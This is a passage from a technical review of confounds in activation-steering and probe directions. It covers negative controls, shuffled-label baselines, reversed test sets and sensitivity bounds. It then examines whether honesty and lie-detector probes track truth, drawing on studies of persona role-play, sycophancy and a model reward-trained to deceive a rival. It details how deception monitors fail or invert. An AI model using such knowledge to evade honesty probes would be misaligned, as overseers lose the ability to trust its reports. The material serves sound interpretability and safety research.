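*Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* cites two 2026 studies as evidence that making directions perpendicular does not guarantee that they affect the model's behaviour independently, since later layers can combine them again.

Erogullari and colleagues also offer a version that gives chosen pairs of concepts extra weight, so a researcher can separate the directions for neckties and moustaches more strongly than those for smiles and cheekbones. Researchers have to choose the pairs based on how they define each concept, because an unbalanced corpus can make two vectors just as similar as a real connection between the concepts would.

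## How can one test whether a direction is still confounded?

After matching texts, weighting them or projecting out a confound, a researcher can't check the result against the concept's true effect, which is known only in invented examples. Epidemiologists have the same problem with drugs and vaccines. They sometimes repeat the analysis on a comparison where the true effect must be zero. If they still find an effect, something other than the drug or vaccine produced it.

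### Negative controls

Such a comparison is called a *negative control*. Bots, Schultze and colleagues (2026) distinguish two kinds in *Negative controls and how to use them*. A *negative-control exposure* replaces the drug with something that can't affect the outcome, and a *negative-control outcome* replaces the outcome with something the drug can't affect. Infections in the ten days after a COVID-19 vaccination are an example of the second kind, because the vaccine is not thought to affect them that early. *Sensitivity analysis for causality in observational studies for regulatory science* therefore recommends rejecting any method that finds an effect in that period.

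The replacement used in a negative control must also share the biases of whatever it replaces, or we can't learn anything about those biases from a result of zero. Bots and colleagues cite a review of 184 papers with negative controls, only 4.3% of which explained why the biases should be the same.

For a concept direction, the exposure is the concept label, so a control exposure is a placebo label that is associated with the same confounds but has nothing to do with the concept. Wyss, Hansen and colleagues (2025), in *Undersmoothed LASSO Models for Propensity Score Weighting and Synthetic Negative Control Exposures*, generate placebo exposures at random from the propensity score and test them only on people who did not take the drug. The equivalent in the sentiment corpus is to use only the 500 complaints. Each complaint about a restaurant gets the placebo label with probability 0.9, and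 each complaint about a railway with probability 0.1. On average, 45 complaints of each kind get it. None of the complaints contains praise, so a sound method should find no difference between those with and without the placebo label. The plain difference in means is about (0, 0.98), which is entirely due to topic. The weighted difference is zero, so weighting passes the test.

Placebo labels based on topic can't detect that praise is also shorter than complaints on the same topic. To test for unlisted confounds, a researcher can collect texts without sentiment from the same two sources, such as questions about opening hours and questions about timetables, and use the source as the placebo label. The difference in means then reflects topic, length, register and anything else that separates the sources. If it points the same way as the supposed sentiment direction, that direction may consist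 largely of these differences.

Strictly, a control outcome is a property that the concept can't change. Praising a restaurant doesn't change what the text is about, so the familiar balance check, comparing the topics of the two groups, already tests a control outcome. For a finished direction, it is more useful to test on texts in which the confound varies and the concept does not. Along the confounded direction (1, 1.6), neutral restaurant texts score 3.2 points higher than neutral railway texts, while praise scores only 1 point higher than a complaint on the same topic. *Falsifying Discriminant Validity of Predictive Algorithms* (2026) applies similar reasoning to predictive algorithms in general, treating a model as suspect if it is good at predicting something it should not be measuring.

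Failing on such a test set disqualifies a direction as a detector, but it doesn't prove that the estimate is biased. If the true effect of praise is (1, 1), even a perfectly estimated direction gives restaurant texts 2 extra points, because praise and topic affect the same entry. The control itself can also be faulty. Penning de Vries and Groenwold (2023) point out in *Negative controls* that measurement error or selection can produce a spurious association without any unmeasured confounding. For instance, if some of the "neutral" restaurant texts are mildly enthusiastic, the control will fail for that reason alone.

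A direction can pass the control test and still be confounded, because the test set may be too small to reveal a bias or two biases may cancel. For example, if the topic adds 3.2 points to the scores of neutral restaurant texts and their shortness subtracts 3.2, the control shows no bias. But the two biases may not cancel in the corpus that produced the direction, because topic and length may be imbalanced differently there. Penning de Vries and Groenwold add that a small bias in the control can accompany a large one in the main comparison.

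Bots and colleagues recommend deciding in advance what will count as a null result. This is especially important for vectors, because sampling error gives every placebo direction some length. Shuffling the placebo labels many times and recomputing the direction each time shows how long it gets by chance.

### Control tasks and shuffled labels

Interpretability researchers have their own tradition of placebo labels, which goes back to *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019). Hewitt and Liang worried that a probe might learn a task by itself instead of reading the answer from the activations. They gave every word in the vocabulary a random part of speech and trained probes to predict these tags, which a probe can do only by memorising words. They called the gap between accuracy on the real task and on the control task *selectivity*. A linear probe scored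 97.2% on real tags and 71.2% on random ones. A small neural network scored about the same on the real tags (97.3%) but 92.8% on the random ones, so its accuracy is much weaker evidence about the activations.

Memorisation is a minor concern for a difference in means, which has no weights to train. *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt* (2026) makes this point about directions computed from one set of texts and scored on another. High selectivity, meaning far better accuracy on real labels than on random ones, doesn't rule out confounding. If topic correlates with sentiment, a probe that reads only the topic would also have high selectivity for sentiment. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey, nevertheless treats high selectivity as a sign that the activations genuinely encode the target property.

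Shuffling the labels, a common test, has the same problem. *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts* (2026) reports that a probe for correct medical answers fell from an AUROC of at least 0.71 to 0.49 on average when the training labels were shuffled, and concludes that the probe detects correctness rather than spurious structure. But shuffling breaks the labels' link to every confound as well as to correctness, so a probe that relied entirely on a confound would also have fallen to chance.

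Shuffling *within* each value of the confound avoids this. In the sentiment corpus, the researcher shuffles the labels of the restaurant texts among themselves and does the same for the railway texts. Each topic keeps its share of positive labels, so the imbalance stays at 0.8. These are the AUROCs when each direction predicts the labels that produced it, ignoring noise:

| Labels | AUROC |
|---|---|
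| Real | 0.99 |
| Shuffled within each topic | 0.90 |
| Shuffled across the whole corpus | 0.50 |

The direction seems excellent compared with the full shuffle, but its advantage over the within-topic shuffle is only 0.09. The average direction from the within-topic shuffle is (0.64, 1.6). Subtracting it from the real direction leaves (0.36, 0), which is the within-topic part of the earlier decomposition.

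*Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses probes to predict whether copying an activation from a model's written reasoning into another run will succeed. Activations from earlier positions in the reasoning succeed more often, so the researchers controlled for position by shuffling the labels only among activations from the same position. All 50 probes beat this control, by an average AUROC of 0.284 for a Llama model and 0.263 for a Qwen model, so their predictions depended on more than position.

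Another useful baseline is the best classifier that doesn't use activations. *Excess Separability* (2026), which looks for signs that a model was trained on a benchmark, requires baselines from both randomised labels and the strongest classifier that uses only surface differences between the two sets. In the sentiment corpus, a classifier given only the topic already reaches 0.90. *Probing the Probes* (2025) compares concept vectors with vectors trained to detect features that merely accompany the concept, and reports that probes with high accuracy often rely heavily on such features.

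### Test sets that reverse the association

A test set in which concept and confound are anti-correlated shows more clearly than a balanced one whether a direction is still confounded. The table compares four directions on the original sentiment corpus, a balanced version, and a version in which 90% of the praise is about railways and 90% of the complaints are about restaurants.

| Direction responds to | Original | Balanced | Reversed |
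|---|---|---|---|
| Praise only | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Praise and topic, (1, 1.6) | 0.99 | 0.75 | 0.19 |
| Topic only | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.10 |
| Neither | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

On the balanced texts, a direction that responds only to topic looks the same as one that responds to nothing, and the mixed direction looks like a mediocre sentiment detector. The reversed texts separate all four directions. A weak detector scores near 0.5, so a score far below 0.5 means the detector is responding to something that consistently goes with the opposite label. Some lie detectors in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026), covered in the next section, fell below chance in this way.

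How far below chance a score must be to count as unusual depends on the texts. If two groups of texts differ strongly in any respect, a random direction may also separate them, with either group scoring higher. *Decomposition-Induced Context-Memory Conflict* (2026) reports AUROCs of 0.22 and 0.18 for a probe at two layers of a model. Both were significantly below 0.5, but random directions often gave scores just as extreme. The researcher should therefore score a few hundred random directions on the same texts and compare the tested direction's score with the spread of theirs. *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt* uses two controls, randomised labels and random directions, and standardises by the spread of each because the controls differ more in spread than in average.

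A score reliably below chance shows that the detector follows the confound, but not why. In Lu's experiment on correct answers and self-judgement, a direction from a crossed design still ranked the conflicting answers the wrong way round, possibly because the two effects overlap.

### Confounds that nobody listed

All of these tests require some idea of where the confound might be. *Sensitivity analysis* instead calculates how strong an unknown confound would have to be to explain the result.

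By the bias formula, the error in the direction $\delta$ is $Dc$. If the true effect has a cosine similarity of only $\rho$ with $\delta$, where $\rho$ is between 0 and 1, the error must be at least as long as the shortest path from $\delta$ to a line at that angle:

$$|D|\,\|c\| \;\ge\; \|\delta\|\sqrt{1-\rho^2}.$$

The table gives the minimum length of $c$, as a multiple of the length of the direction.

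| Imbalance $D$ | To lower the cosine to 0.9 | To account for the whole direction |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 8.7 | 20 |
| 0.1 | 4.4 | 10 |
| 0.2 | 2.2 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 0.9 | 2 |
| 0.8 | 0.5 | 1.25 |

The researcher can judge whether such a confound is plausible by measuring the effects of known properties, such as language, format and length, on the same scale. If switching from prose to a bulleted list moves the activation by five times the direction's length, an unnoticed formatting imbalance of 20 percentage points could account for the whole direction. If no property anyone can think of moves the activation by more than twice the direction's length, an imbalance of 10 percentage points can't lower the cosine to 0.9. If there are several unlisted confounds, the bound applies to the sum of their errors.

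Pan (2026), in *Identifiability and partial identification under spatial confounding in additive risk models*, uses a measured property differently, to bound the bias from the remaining confounds. Suppose the gap between praise and complaints along some fixed axis is 5, and adjusting for length lowers it to 4. If all the remaining confounds together bias the gap by no more than length did, the true gap is between 3 and 5. They would have to bias it four times as much as length did to account for the whole adjusted gap. The range extends both ways because the shift from adjusting for length doesn't show whether the remaining bias raises or lowers the gap. A control outcome can narrow the range, and can also show that the assumed limit on the remaining bias is too low.

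### What successful steering proves

A direction can steer a model because of its confound, like the earlier harm direction that causes refusals through its violence component. Researchers therefore compare the direction's effect with that of control directions.

In *STEERCHECK*, Luo, Liang and Xuan (2026) examined how much the usual controls can rule out. They built a direction against sycophancy, the tendency to agree with the user, from the average difference within pairs of texts. They then compared it with hundreds of other directions in Qwen3-14B, scaling each to disturb the model's predictions on unrelated prompts by about the same amount. This is fairer than giving all directions the same length, because some directions disturb the model much more than others at the same length.

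On average, 320 purely random directions had 26.5% of the real direction's effect, and none matched it. The real direction also beat 320 random directions drawn from the eight dimensions in which the activations varied most. It narrowly failed against a third set, which Luo and colleagues made by randomly flipping the sign of each pair's difference before averaging. Four of those 320 directions had a larger effect, and the corrected p-value of 0.016 was above their threshold of 0.01.

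Flipping signs is supposed to destroy the concept and keep everything else, but a quarter of the flipped directions had a cosine similarity above 0.5 with the original. If $d_i$ is the difference within pair $i$ and $u$ is the original direction scaled to length 1, the typical size of that similarity is about

$$A = \frac{\sqrt{\operatorname{mean}\big[(d_i\cdot u)^2\big]}}{\sqrt{\operatorname{mean}\big[\|d_i\|^2\big]}}.$$

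When the pairs all differ in much the same way, almost any combination of their differences lies along the common direction, forwards or backwards. Adding pairs doesn't help. In this case $A$ was 0.61, close to the measured value of 0.58. A confound present in every pair also raises $A$, and the flipped directions retain it along with the concept. So none of the three comparisons can distinguish a direction for the concept from one for its confound.

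A model that has learned to contradict its user will look less sycophantic whenever the user is wrong. Luo and colleagues tested for this separately by taking 64 facts and writing two prompts for each, one with a mistaken user and one with a user who was right. They used two models and two ways of scoring answers. Steering improved the result for mistaken users in all four combinations, but in three of them it also made the model do worse when the user was right, which suggests contrariness rather than a commitment to facts. The results were different when people rated freely written answers. In DeepSeek-V2-Lite, steering raised the share of answers with the correct fact by 17 percentage points when the user was wrong and did no clear harm when the user was right. In Qwen, it had little effect.

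Luo and colleagues also ran *positive controls*, cases where a direction should pass the test. Without them, a failure might only mean that no direction can pass. A direction for continuing English text in French passed all the comparisons in both models. A direction for making text less toxic, which they expected to be a harder case, passed in DeepSeek but not in Qwen. None of the passes held in a sensitivity analysis that allowed a small departure from the assumption that the two texts in each pair are interchangeable.

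### Random directions, yes-bias and inverted vectors

Random directions are a common baseline because people assume they do nothing, which is roughly true in some experiments. *From Geometry to Behavior* (2026) reports that random vectors left a score for analogies in a model's explanations at about 3.22, while the analogy vector raised it to 3.94. The researchers also checked whether the vector merely simplified the prose. On creative-writing prompts, the steered text contained more analogies and stayed fluent. It also grew from 49 to 57 tokens, so a preference for longer answers remains possible.

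In other experiments, steering along a random direction also changes the output. In *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs*, Jung, Kim and colleagues (2026) steered a model towards or away from "social" events in its stories, such as a change in the relationship between two characters. At a high strength, the intended direction raised the share of social events by 17 percentage points, and its negative lowered it by 24. A random direction also lowered it, so part of the 24-point drop may come simply from disturbing the model.

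An average effect near zero among control vectors isn't enough to rule out confounding. In *How Far Can You Steer?* (2026), the steering vectors had an average effect of 0.124, while random vectors, vectors from shuffled labels and vectors with matched side effects all averaged close to zero. But a vector from shuffled labels is about as likely to point against the behaviour as towards it, so large effects of opposite sign can cancel in the average. The comparison has to use the whole distribution of effects, and the study had only 20 random draws for each.

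Adding a concept vector can have side effects that need a separate control. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2026) added concept vectors to the activations of Anthropic's Claude models and asked whether they detected an injected thought. At the best setting, Claude Opus 4.1 detected the injection and named the concept in about 20% of trials, and it never reported a thought in 100 trials without an injection. Because the vectors might have made the model more likely to answer "yes" to any question, Lindsey also injected them while asking unrelated questions to which it normally answers "no". The rate of "yes" did not rise. Epidemiologists call this kind of test a negative-control outcome, because an injected thought about bread should not affect those answers but a general bias towards "yes" would. Random vectors also led the model to report an injected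 thought in 9 of 100 trials, though they needed a greater strength, so detecting an injection is less specific to concept vectors than naming the concept correctly.

Steering can also fail for a direction that detects its concept very well. In *Inverted Detection and Control in Steering Vectors*, Torop, Masoomi and Dy (2026) computed differences in means for single attention heads, the parts of a layer that carry information between tokens. In three models and for five concepts, they found directions that scored higher on texts with the concept but suppressed the concept when added. One of the 45 they selected for study, for wealth-seeking in a Qwen model, had an AUROC of 0.97, yet adding more of it made the model choose wealth-seeking answers less often.

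Confounding can produce such an inversion. In the earlier example where the restaurant topic lowers the same entry that praise raises, the difference in means was (−0.6, 0). This direction detects praise in its own corpus with an AUROC of 0.81, because most praise is about restaurants, but adding it moves the activation towards complaint. Torop and colleagues didn't test whether confounding caused the inversions they studied. They found that adding an inverted vector lowered the concept's score in later heads. The sign of that change distinguished inverted from ordinary vectors with 82% accuracy before the model generated any text. When they used the sign to decide which vectors to flip in a standard steering method, results improved in 27 of 30 experiments.

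Adding a direction and removing it also test different claims. *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) compares the two tests on 405 features of a model. Of the 222 features whose removal gave no evidence that the model relied on them for the concept, 100 still promoted the concept when added. Those 100 can influence the output, but the model may not normally use them for the concept.

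### The choice of comparison words

Lindsey computed most of the concept vectors by recording the activation for a request such as "Tell me about bread" and subtracting the average activation for the same request with other, randomly chosen words in place of "bread". Each of these vectors therefore depends on the other words chosen.

| Comparison words | Their average | Vector for "bread" |
|---|---|---|
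| Abstract nouns | (0, 0, 0) | (3, 2, 1) |
| Tools and furniture | (0, 2, 0) | (3, 0, 1) |
| Other foods | (3, 2, 0) | (0, 0, 1) |

Each of these vectors is a valid estimate of the effect of replacing a different set of words with "bread". But a model that reports an injected thought about food after receiving the first vector might not do so after receiving the third. A researcher who used only one set of words couldn't tell how much the result depended on that set.

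Changing the comparison set shifts the vectors for all words by the same amount. If the comparison words are mostly concrete, the vectors for "justice", "peace" and "betrayal" will all contain a component for abstractness. Lindsey found that Opus 4.1 was best at recognising abstract nouns, and this shared component could contribute to that result. Adding more concrete words to the comparison set would not remove it. One can test for this by computing the vector against two or three deliberately different sets and checking whether the direction and its effect on the model persist. Negated vectors need particular caution. The negated vector for "bread", for example, points from "bread" towards an average of unrelated words, which has no obvious meaning, yet injecting negated vectors made the model report a thought about as often as injecting the originals did.

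### In which order to run the tests

The tests that take the least work should come first, because a failure there can make the more laborious ones pointless. Before computing any activations, the researcher should write down the likely confounds and what will count as a null result, check whether the two groups are balanced, and train a classifier on surface properties such as topic and length. If that classifier scores as high as the researcher hopes the direction will, collecting new texts is a better use of effort than further testing.

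Placebo labels, within-confound shuffles and alternative comparison sets need few new texts, and often none, so these tests can be run as soon as the activations exist. The next step is to test the direction on new texts, starting with a reversed set for the confound with the largest product of imbalance and effect. Random directions should be scored on the same texts. Sensitivity analysis should come after these steps because it uses the measured effects of the known confounds as a yardstick, and there is no reason to calculate the strength of a hypothetical confound while a real one is still in the direction.

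The last test is steering, which begins with a positive control. The researcher then steers with both signs of the direction, compares the results with those from random directions that disturb the model equally, and includes prompts on which the concept and its most likely confound would lead to different answers. A direction that passes the earlier tests but fails to steer can still serve as a detector. If it steers well but failed the earlier tests, it may still be useful for controlling the model, but it is probably mislabeled.

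## Do honesty directions track honesty?

Honesty directions are at particular risk of being mislabelled, because a model that tells the truth is usually also saying what it believes, following its instructions and producing likely text. A direction computed from honest and dishonest answers may track any of these.

### What the training texts confuse

Suppose someone asks a model whether the Earth goes round the Sun. The model may have no special instructions, an instruction to lie, or an instruction to play an ancient astronomer who thinks the Sun goes round the Earth.

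| Setting and answer | True | Told to lie | Follows instructions | Likely text | Fits the persona's belief |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No special instructions, "Yes" | yes | no | yes | yes | yes |
| No special instructions, "No" | no | no | no | no | no |
| Told to lie, "Yes" | yes | yes | no | no | yes |
| Told to lie, "No" | no | yes | yes | yes | no |
| Astronomer, "Yes" | yes | no | no | no | no |
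| Astronomer, "No" | no | no | yes | yes | yes |

A sixth property is whether the model believes the answer. Here that coincides with whether the answer is true, but the two differ when the model is mistaken.

If a researcher uses only the first two rows, truth is perfectly confounded with obedience, likelihood and the persona's belief. Comparing the first row (an honest answer) with the fourth (a lie told on request) confounds truth with the instruction instead. Some training sets place the same true statement after an honest and a dishonest instruction, as in the first and third rows, so truth does not vary. Obedience and likelihood agree in all six rows because trained models usually follow instructions, so separating the two requires specially designed texts.

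### Truth and negation

Researchers first ran into this problem with negated statements. In *The Geometry of Truth*, Marks and Tegmark (2023) computed truth directions for Llama 2 models as differences in means over short statements such as "The city of Paris is in France." In the affirmative statements about cities, truth had a correlation of 0.85 with the log probability that the largest model assigned to the text. In the negated statements, the correlation was −0.63, because the model still assigns a high probability to "France" after "The city of Paris is not in". Marks and Tegmark therefore added negated statements to some of their training sets.

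Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024), in *Truth is Universal*, explained why probes trained on affirmative statements had failed on negated ones. Let $y$ be 1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, and let $p$ be 1 for an affirmative statement and −1 for a negated one. Leaving out everything unrelated to truth, their account amounts to

$$h = y\,t_G + yp\,t_P,$$

where $t_G$ is a general truth direction and $t_P$ depends on polarity, that is, on whether the statement contains a negation. The difference in means is $2(t_G + t_P)$ for affirmative statements, $2(t_G - t_P)$ for negated ones, and $2t_G$ for an equal mix. The product $yp$ is 1 whenever the city and the country belong together, with or without a "not". On affirmative statements, truth is therefore perfectly aliased with mere association.

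If $t_G$ and $t_P$ are perpendicular, the dot product of the affirmative and negated directions is $4(\|t_G\|^2 - \|t_P\|^2)$. When $t_P$ is longer, the product is negative, and a direction from affirmative statements ranks negated ones backwards. In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) found this reversal in the early layers of Llama-3.1-8B. From layer 4 to layer 10, a trained probe had an AUROC near 0 on negated statements. At layer 12, which Bürger and colleagues had analysed, the two directions explained about equal shares of the truth-related variance. By the middle layers, $t_G$ dominated, and the probe worked on negated statements too. The mix of two directions therefore seems to be a stage in the model's processing.

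Poulis and colleagues also found that truth became readable later in the network for arithmetic than for simple facts, and that asking the model to judge correctness changed the direction. Bürger's own summary of *Truth is Universal* reports that a classifier built from both directions detected lies in realistic scenarios with 95% accuracy, compared with 79% for logistic regression. When a reader asked whether $t_G$ might be a combination of other features, Bürger replied that the experiments could not rule this out.

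### Lie detectors under role-play

In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (September 2026), von Klinski and colleagues tested whether existing probes follow the truth or the beliefs of the persona a model is playing. They wrote system prompts for 15 personas who deny well-known facts. Five are real-world types, such as a flat-earther; five come from fiction, such as a Party member from Orwell's *1984*; and five come from history, such as a medieval physician. Each of three models answered 1,486 yes-or-no questions twice, once as a helpful assistant and once as a persona, for a total of 8,916 responses. A judge model and then one of the researchers checked that the assistant's answer was right and the persona's was wrong.

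They count an answer as a lie if it contradicts what the model consistently says as the default assistant. This includes a model saying the Earth is flat while playing a flat-earther. The model is not lying in the ordinary sense, but the user gets the same false answer as if it were.

When each answer follows the prompt that produced it, every false answer comes after a persona prompt, so the system prompt identifies the label. Von Klinski and colleagues therefore added a *shared-persona* condition, which places both the true and false answers after the persona prompt. In this condition, the false answer is also the more likely one and the only one that obeys the prompt.

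They then wrote three tests, each of which opposes truth to one possible confound:

- For likelihood, the model sees a quiz in which wrong answers earn points and most earlier answers are wrong, so another wrong answer is more likely than a right one.
- For persona belief, the system prompt says that a character called Nora privately thinks 7 × 6 is 13, but leaves open whether Nora's answer will reflect this.
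- For compliance, the prompt asks for a number in a certain kind of bracket. The right answer uses the wrong brackets and the wrong answer uses the right ones. Both bracket styles take both roles, so the shape of the bracket gives nothing away.

The table shows AUROCs for Llama 3.3 70B. A value below 0.5 means that the probe tends to rank false answers as more truthful than true ones. The eight earlier probes take up nine rows because one appears in two versions.

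| What the training texts contrast | Estimator | Original prompts | Shared persona | Likelihood | Persona belief | Compliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True and false statements | logistic regression | 0.628 | 0.607 | 0.982 | 0.621 | 0.070 |
| The same, in chat format | logistic regression | 0.899 | 0.885 | 1.000 | 0.791 | 0.105 |
| Honest and dishonest instructions | logistic regression | 0.862 | 0.438 | 0.399 | 0.747 | 0.170 |
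| Characters with a motive to be honest or to deceive | logistic regression | 0.941 | 0.819 | 0.720 | 0.640 | 0.393 |
| Honest and untruthful instructions | principal component | 0.921 | 0.824 | 0.588 | 1.000 | 0.069 |
| Replies to "Did you lie?" | logistic regression | 0.901 | 0.328 | 1.000 | 0.993 | 0.141 |
| Answers that repeat or contradict the context | logistic regression | 0.906 | 0.901 | 0.639 | 1.000 | 0.032 |
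| "Yes" minus "no" to "Are you a helpful AI?" | single difference | 0.549 | 0.325 | 0.791 | 1.000 | 0.046 |
| "Yes" minus "no" to "Are you being deceptive?" | single difference | 0.196 | 0.655 | 0.643 | 0.000 | 0.956 |
| New probe | logistic regression | 0.980 | 0.976 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

The score of the probe trained on honest and dishonest instructions fell from 0.862 to 0.438 once both answers shared a prompt, as expected if its direction mostly represents the instruction. The score of the probe based on "Did you lie?" fell further, from 0.901 to 0.328. That probe scored 0.991 when the researchers placed both answers after the helpful-assistant prompt instead, so the drop is not simply due to the model reading an answer written under another prompt.

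On the compliance test, seven of the nine rows are below 0.2. The row at 0.956 does not count as a success, because that probe ranked answers backwards with the original prompts and in the persona-belief test.

However, compliance can't be the whole explanation. The probe trained on answers that repeat or contradict the context had the worst compliance score, 0.032, but reached 0.901 in the shared-persona condition, where the obedient answer is also false. Breaking a rule about brackets and stepping out of a role may change the activations differently.

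Only two of the earlier probes are differences in means, and each uses a single text per group, so the table is mainly evidence about training texts. It is still relevant to differences in means computed from more texts, because perfect aliasing affects both subtraction and logistic regression.

### Training examples that oppose truth and compliance

The new probe in the last row is trained on texts that separate truth from obedience. A third are true and false affirmative statements, a third are negated statements, and a third are what von Klinski and colleagues call forced-opposite questions. In one of these questions, the system prompt tells the model always to answer "No", and the user asks whether oxygen has the symbol O. The training set includes both answers and labels "Yes" as honest, although the model assigns the obedient "No" more than 99% of their combined probability.

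Adding these questions to the chat-format probe, with no new topics, raised its shared-persona score from 0.885 to 0.975 and its compliance score from 0.105 to 1.000. With a third topic, chemical symbols, the shared-persona score was 0.976. An earlier change, reading the activation at the marker that ends the model's turn instead of at the last token of the statement, had raised the original truth probe's shared-persona score by more, from 0.607 to 0.898. It raised compliance only from 0.070 to 0.164.

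The same mixture would not fully remove the effect of obedience from a difference in means. In the ordinary examples, the user asks the model to state a fact, so true answers follow the instruction and false ones do not. The forced-opposite questions reverse this, but they make up only a third of the texts. The obedient share is therefore 2/3 among true answers and 1/3 among false ones, an imbalance of 1/3. By the bias formula, the mean difference would keep a third of the effect of obedience. Making forced-opposite questions half of the training set, or doubling their weight, would remove the imbalance. Logistic regression can do better with the unequal mixture, as it can in the sentiment corpus.

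On Gemma 3 27B and Gemma 4 31B, the new probe scored 0.900 and 0.988 in the shared-persona condition. It did worst on fictional personas. It scored only 0.693 on Gemma 3 for a wizard from the Harry Potter books, perhaps because the training data describe that world in such detail that its facts are entangled with real ones.

Von Klinski and colleagues also give evidence that they have not found every confound. On Gemma 4, the "Did you lie?" probe scored 1.000, 1.000 and 0.990 on the three confound tests but only 0.171 in the shared-persona condition. Something other than the three listed properties must have reversed its ranking.

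### A game with an ally and a rival

Jayabahu uses a simple game to show that a score as low as 0.171 does not imply that the model has hidden or lost the truth. The system prompt states a secret bit, 0 or 1. The model should report the bit truthfully to a user who claims to be an ally and report the opposite to a user who claims to be a rival. It answers with one of two letters, whose meanings change on every trial.

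With an ally, the true bit and the answer the task prescribes are perfectly aliased, so a truth probe trained on ally trials is also a probe for the prescribed answer. With a rival, the two labels are always opposite. Exchanging them reverses every comparison between a positive and a negative example, so

$$\text{AUROC}_{\text{prescribed}} = 1 - \text{AUROC}_{\text{truth}}.$$

On rival trials the two scores must sum to one, whatever the model represents.

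Jayabahu trained Gemma-2-9B with rewards until it deceived the rival on every trial. At the last layer, a probe trained on ally trials had an AUROC for truth of 0.006 on rival trials, averaged across three training runs. Its AUROC for the prescribed answer was 0.994. A probe trained on ally and rival trials together had an AUROC of 1.000 in all three runs, so the true bit was still linearly readable.

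In four trained models, the second probe's direction had a cosine similarity of 0.53 to 0.59 with the first's, so it is not the first probe with its sign flipped. A flipped probe would have a similarity of -1, and would be right about rivals and wrong about allies. Jayabahu used logistic regression, but a similar remedy works for differences in means if truth and the prescribed answer have additive effects. The difference in means then gives the sum of both effects when computed on ally trials alone, but only the effect of truth when computed on an equal mix of ally and rival trials.

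Aliasing makes an inversion possible but not certain. Two other models learned to give rivals a constant answer instead of the opposite one, and their ally-trained probes still scored 0.815 and 0.969 on rival trials.

The game also shows that training a new probe for each prompt can make comparisons between prompts misleading. Jayabahu gave one Llama model 14 differently worded system prompts and trained a new ally probe for each. The probes' AUROCs on rival trials ranged from 0.080 to 1.000. A single probe, trained under another prompt and then frozen, scored between 0.875 and 1.000 on all 14, so the low scores don't show that some prompts reversed the model's representation of truth. For one prompt, the new probe and the frozen probe were both perfect on unseen ally trials but scored 0.080 and 0.986 on the same rival trials. Freezing is not always better. When the model had to infer the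 bit by comparing two quantities, frozen probes from the original game fell as low as 0.282, while retrained probes reached 1.000.

The mixed probe had about 700 training examples and the ally probe about 350, so the jump from 0.006 to 1.000 does not isolate the benefit of separating the labels. The prompt also states the bit, so the mixed probe may be reading a retained copy of it. The version in which the model had to infer the bit partly addresses this concern, because the mixed probe stayed at chance up to layer 16 and reached 1.000 at a later layer, whereas a stated bit was readable by layer 4. But the model in that version deceived rivals on only some trials.

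The mixed direction was better for reading but weaker for steering. In a model that Jayabahu had merely instructed to deceive, the share of truthful answers to rivals when the bit was 1 ranged from 0.37 to 0.52 across different added amounts of the mixed direction, compared with 0.16 to 0.93 for the ally direction.

### Is there one honesty direction?

These results leave open whether a perfectly balanced dataset would reveal a single direction for honesty. Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026) argue in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* that deception is too varied for a single direction to capture. They trained 2,000 probes on Gemma 2 9B, most of them differing in the pair of instructions that told the model to be honest or deceptive. The choice of instructions explained 70.6% of the variation in the probes' scores, compared with 2.5% for the choice of facts in the training statements.

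Their training method makes this result less surprising. Each pair uses the same statement, without its last five tokens, after two different instructions, so only the instruction differs. Changing the instruction therefore changes the quantity being estimated. The researchers conclude that the probes detect an intention to deceive, but the pairs can't separate that from having read an instruction to deceive. In a side experiment, Jayabahu inserted replies that stated no value and so could not be lies, and probes still distinguished the two instructions.

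One example from Natarajan and colleagues looks like the compliance confound again. The model plays a Boeing spokesperson, and a customer asks whether the company knew about software problems in the 737 MAX before the crashes. A probe trained with the standard instructions flagged the truthful answer as deceptive, while one trained with instructions about overt lies did not. They suggest that the standard probe may respond to the model telling the truth when its role calls for a lie.

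The standard instructions gave an average AUROC of 0.689 across ten datasets. The best single replacement reached 0.721, and choosing the best instructions for each dataset reached 0.797. The last figure is optimistic because the researchers chose the instructions after seeing the scores. In a fairer test on 16 synthetic types of deception, the probe designed for a type ranked in the top three for that type in only 8 cases. The probes for six of the types, including evasion, forgery and white lies, also gave highly correlated scores, which suggests that the 16 types don't each need their own direction.

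Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, propose that general and specific truth directions coexist. Their probes for definitions, empirical facts, logic, fiction and ethics transferred well to one another but scored only about 0.55 on sycophantic lies, in which the model gave up its own answer to agree with a user who claimed expertise. The probes did equally badly on statements the model made after being told to play a dishonest person. A probe trained on all the datasets together did well on all of them, so the researchers conclude that a general direction exists even though narrow training does not find it.

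But that general direction cannot be a direction for truth. When the model is told to be dishonest, Ying and colleagues label true statements as lies because they violate what the user expects. Von Klinski and colleagues label a true answer as honest even when the model was told to give the false one. No direction can fit both sets of labels on the same texts. A direction that fits the first set must rank false statements as more honest whenever the model is told to give them, which makes it closer to Jayabahu's prescribed answer.

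Steering experiments give another reason to doubt that the model uses the general direction. In a small Llama model, steering along most of the specific directions slightly increased the preference for correct over incorrect answers on factual questions, while steering along the general direction slightly reduced it. Ying and colleagues suggest that the general direction may be a mixture of specific ones, useful for monitoring but not part of the mechanism that produces the answer.

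*Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception* (Luikham, 2026) compares difference-in-means directions from two settings in Llama-3.1-70B. In one, prompts told the model to deceive, and in the other, they only gave it a reason to. Averaged over the response tokens, the directions from the two settings had a cosine similarity of 0.52 for fabrication and 0.44 for omission, compared with 0.011 by chance. At the last token of the prompt, the similarities were only 0.05 and 0.01. Some of the overlap may come from confounds common to both settings. For example, answers that omit a fact may be shorter in both.

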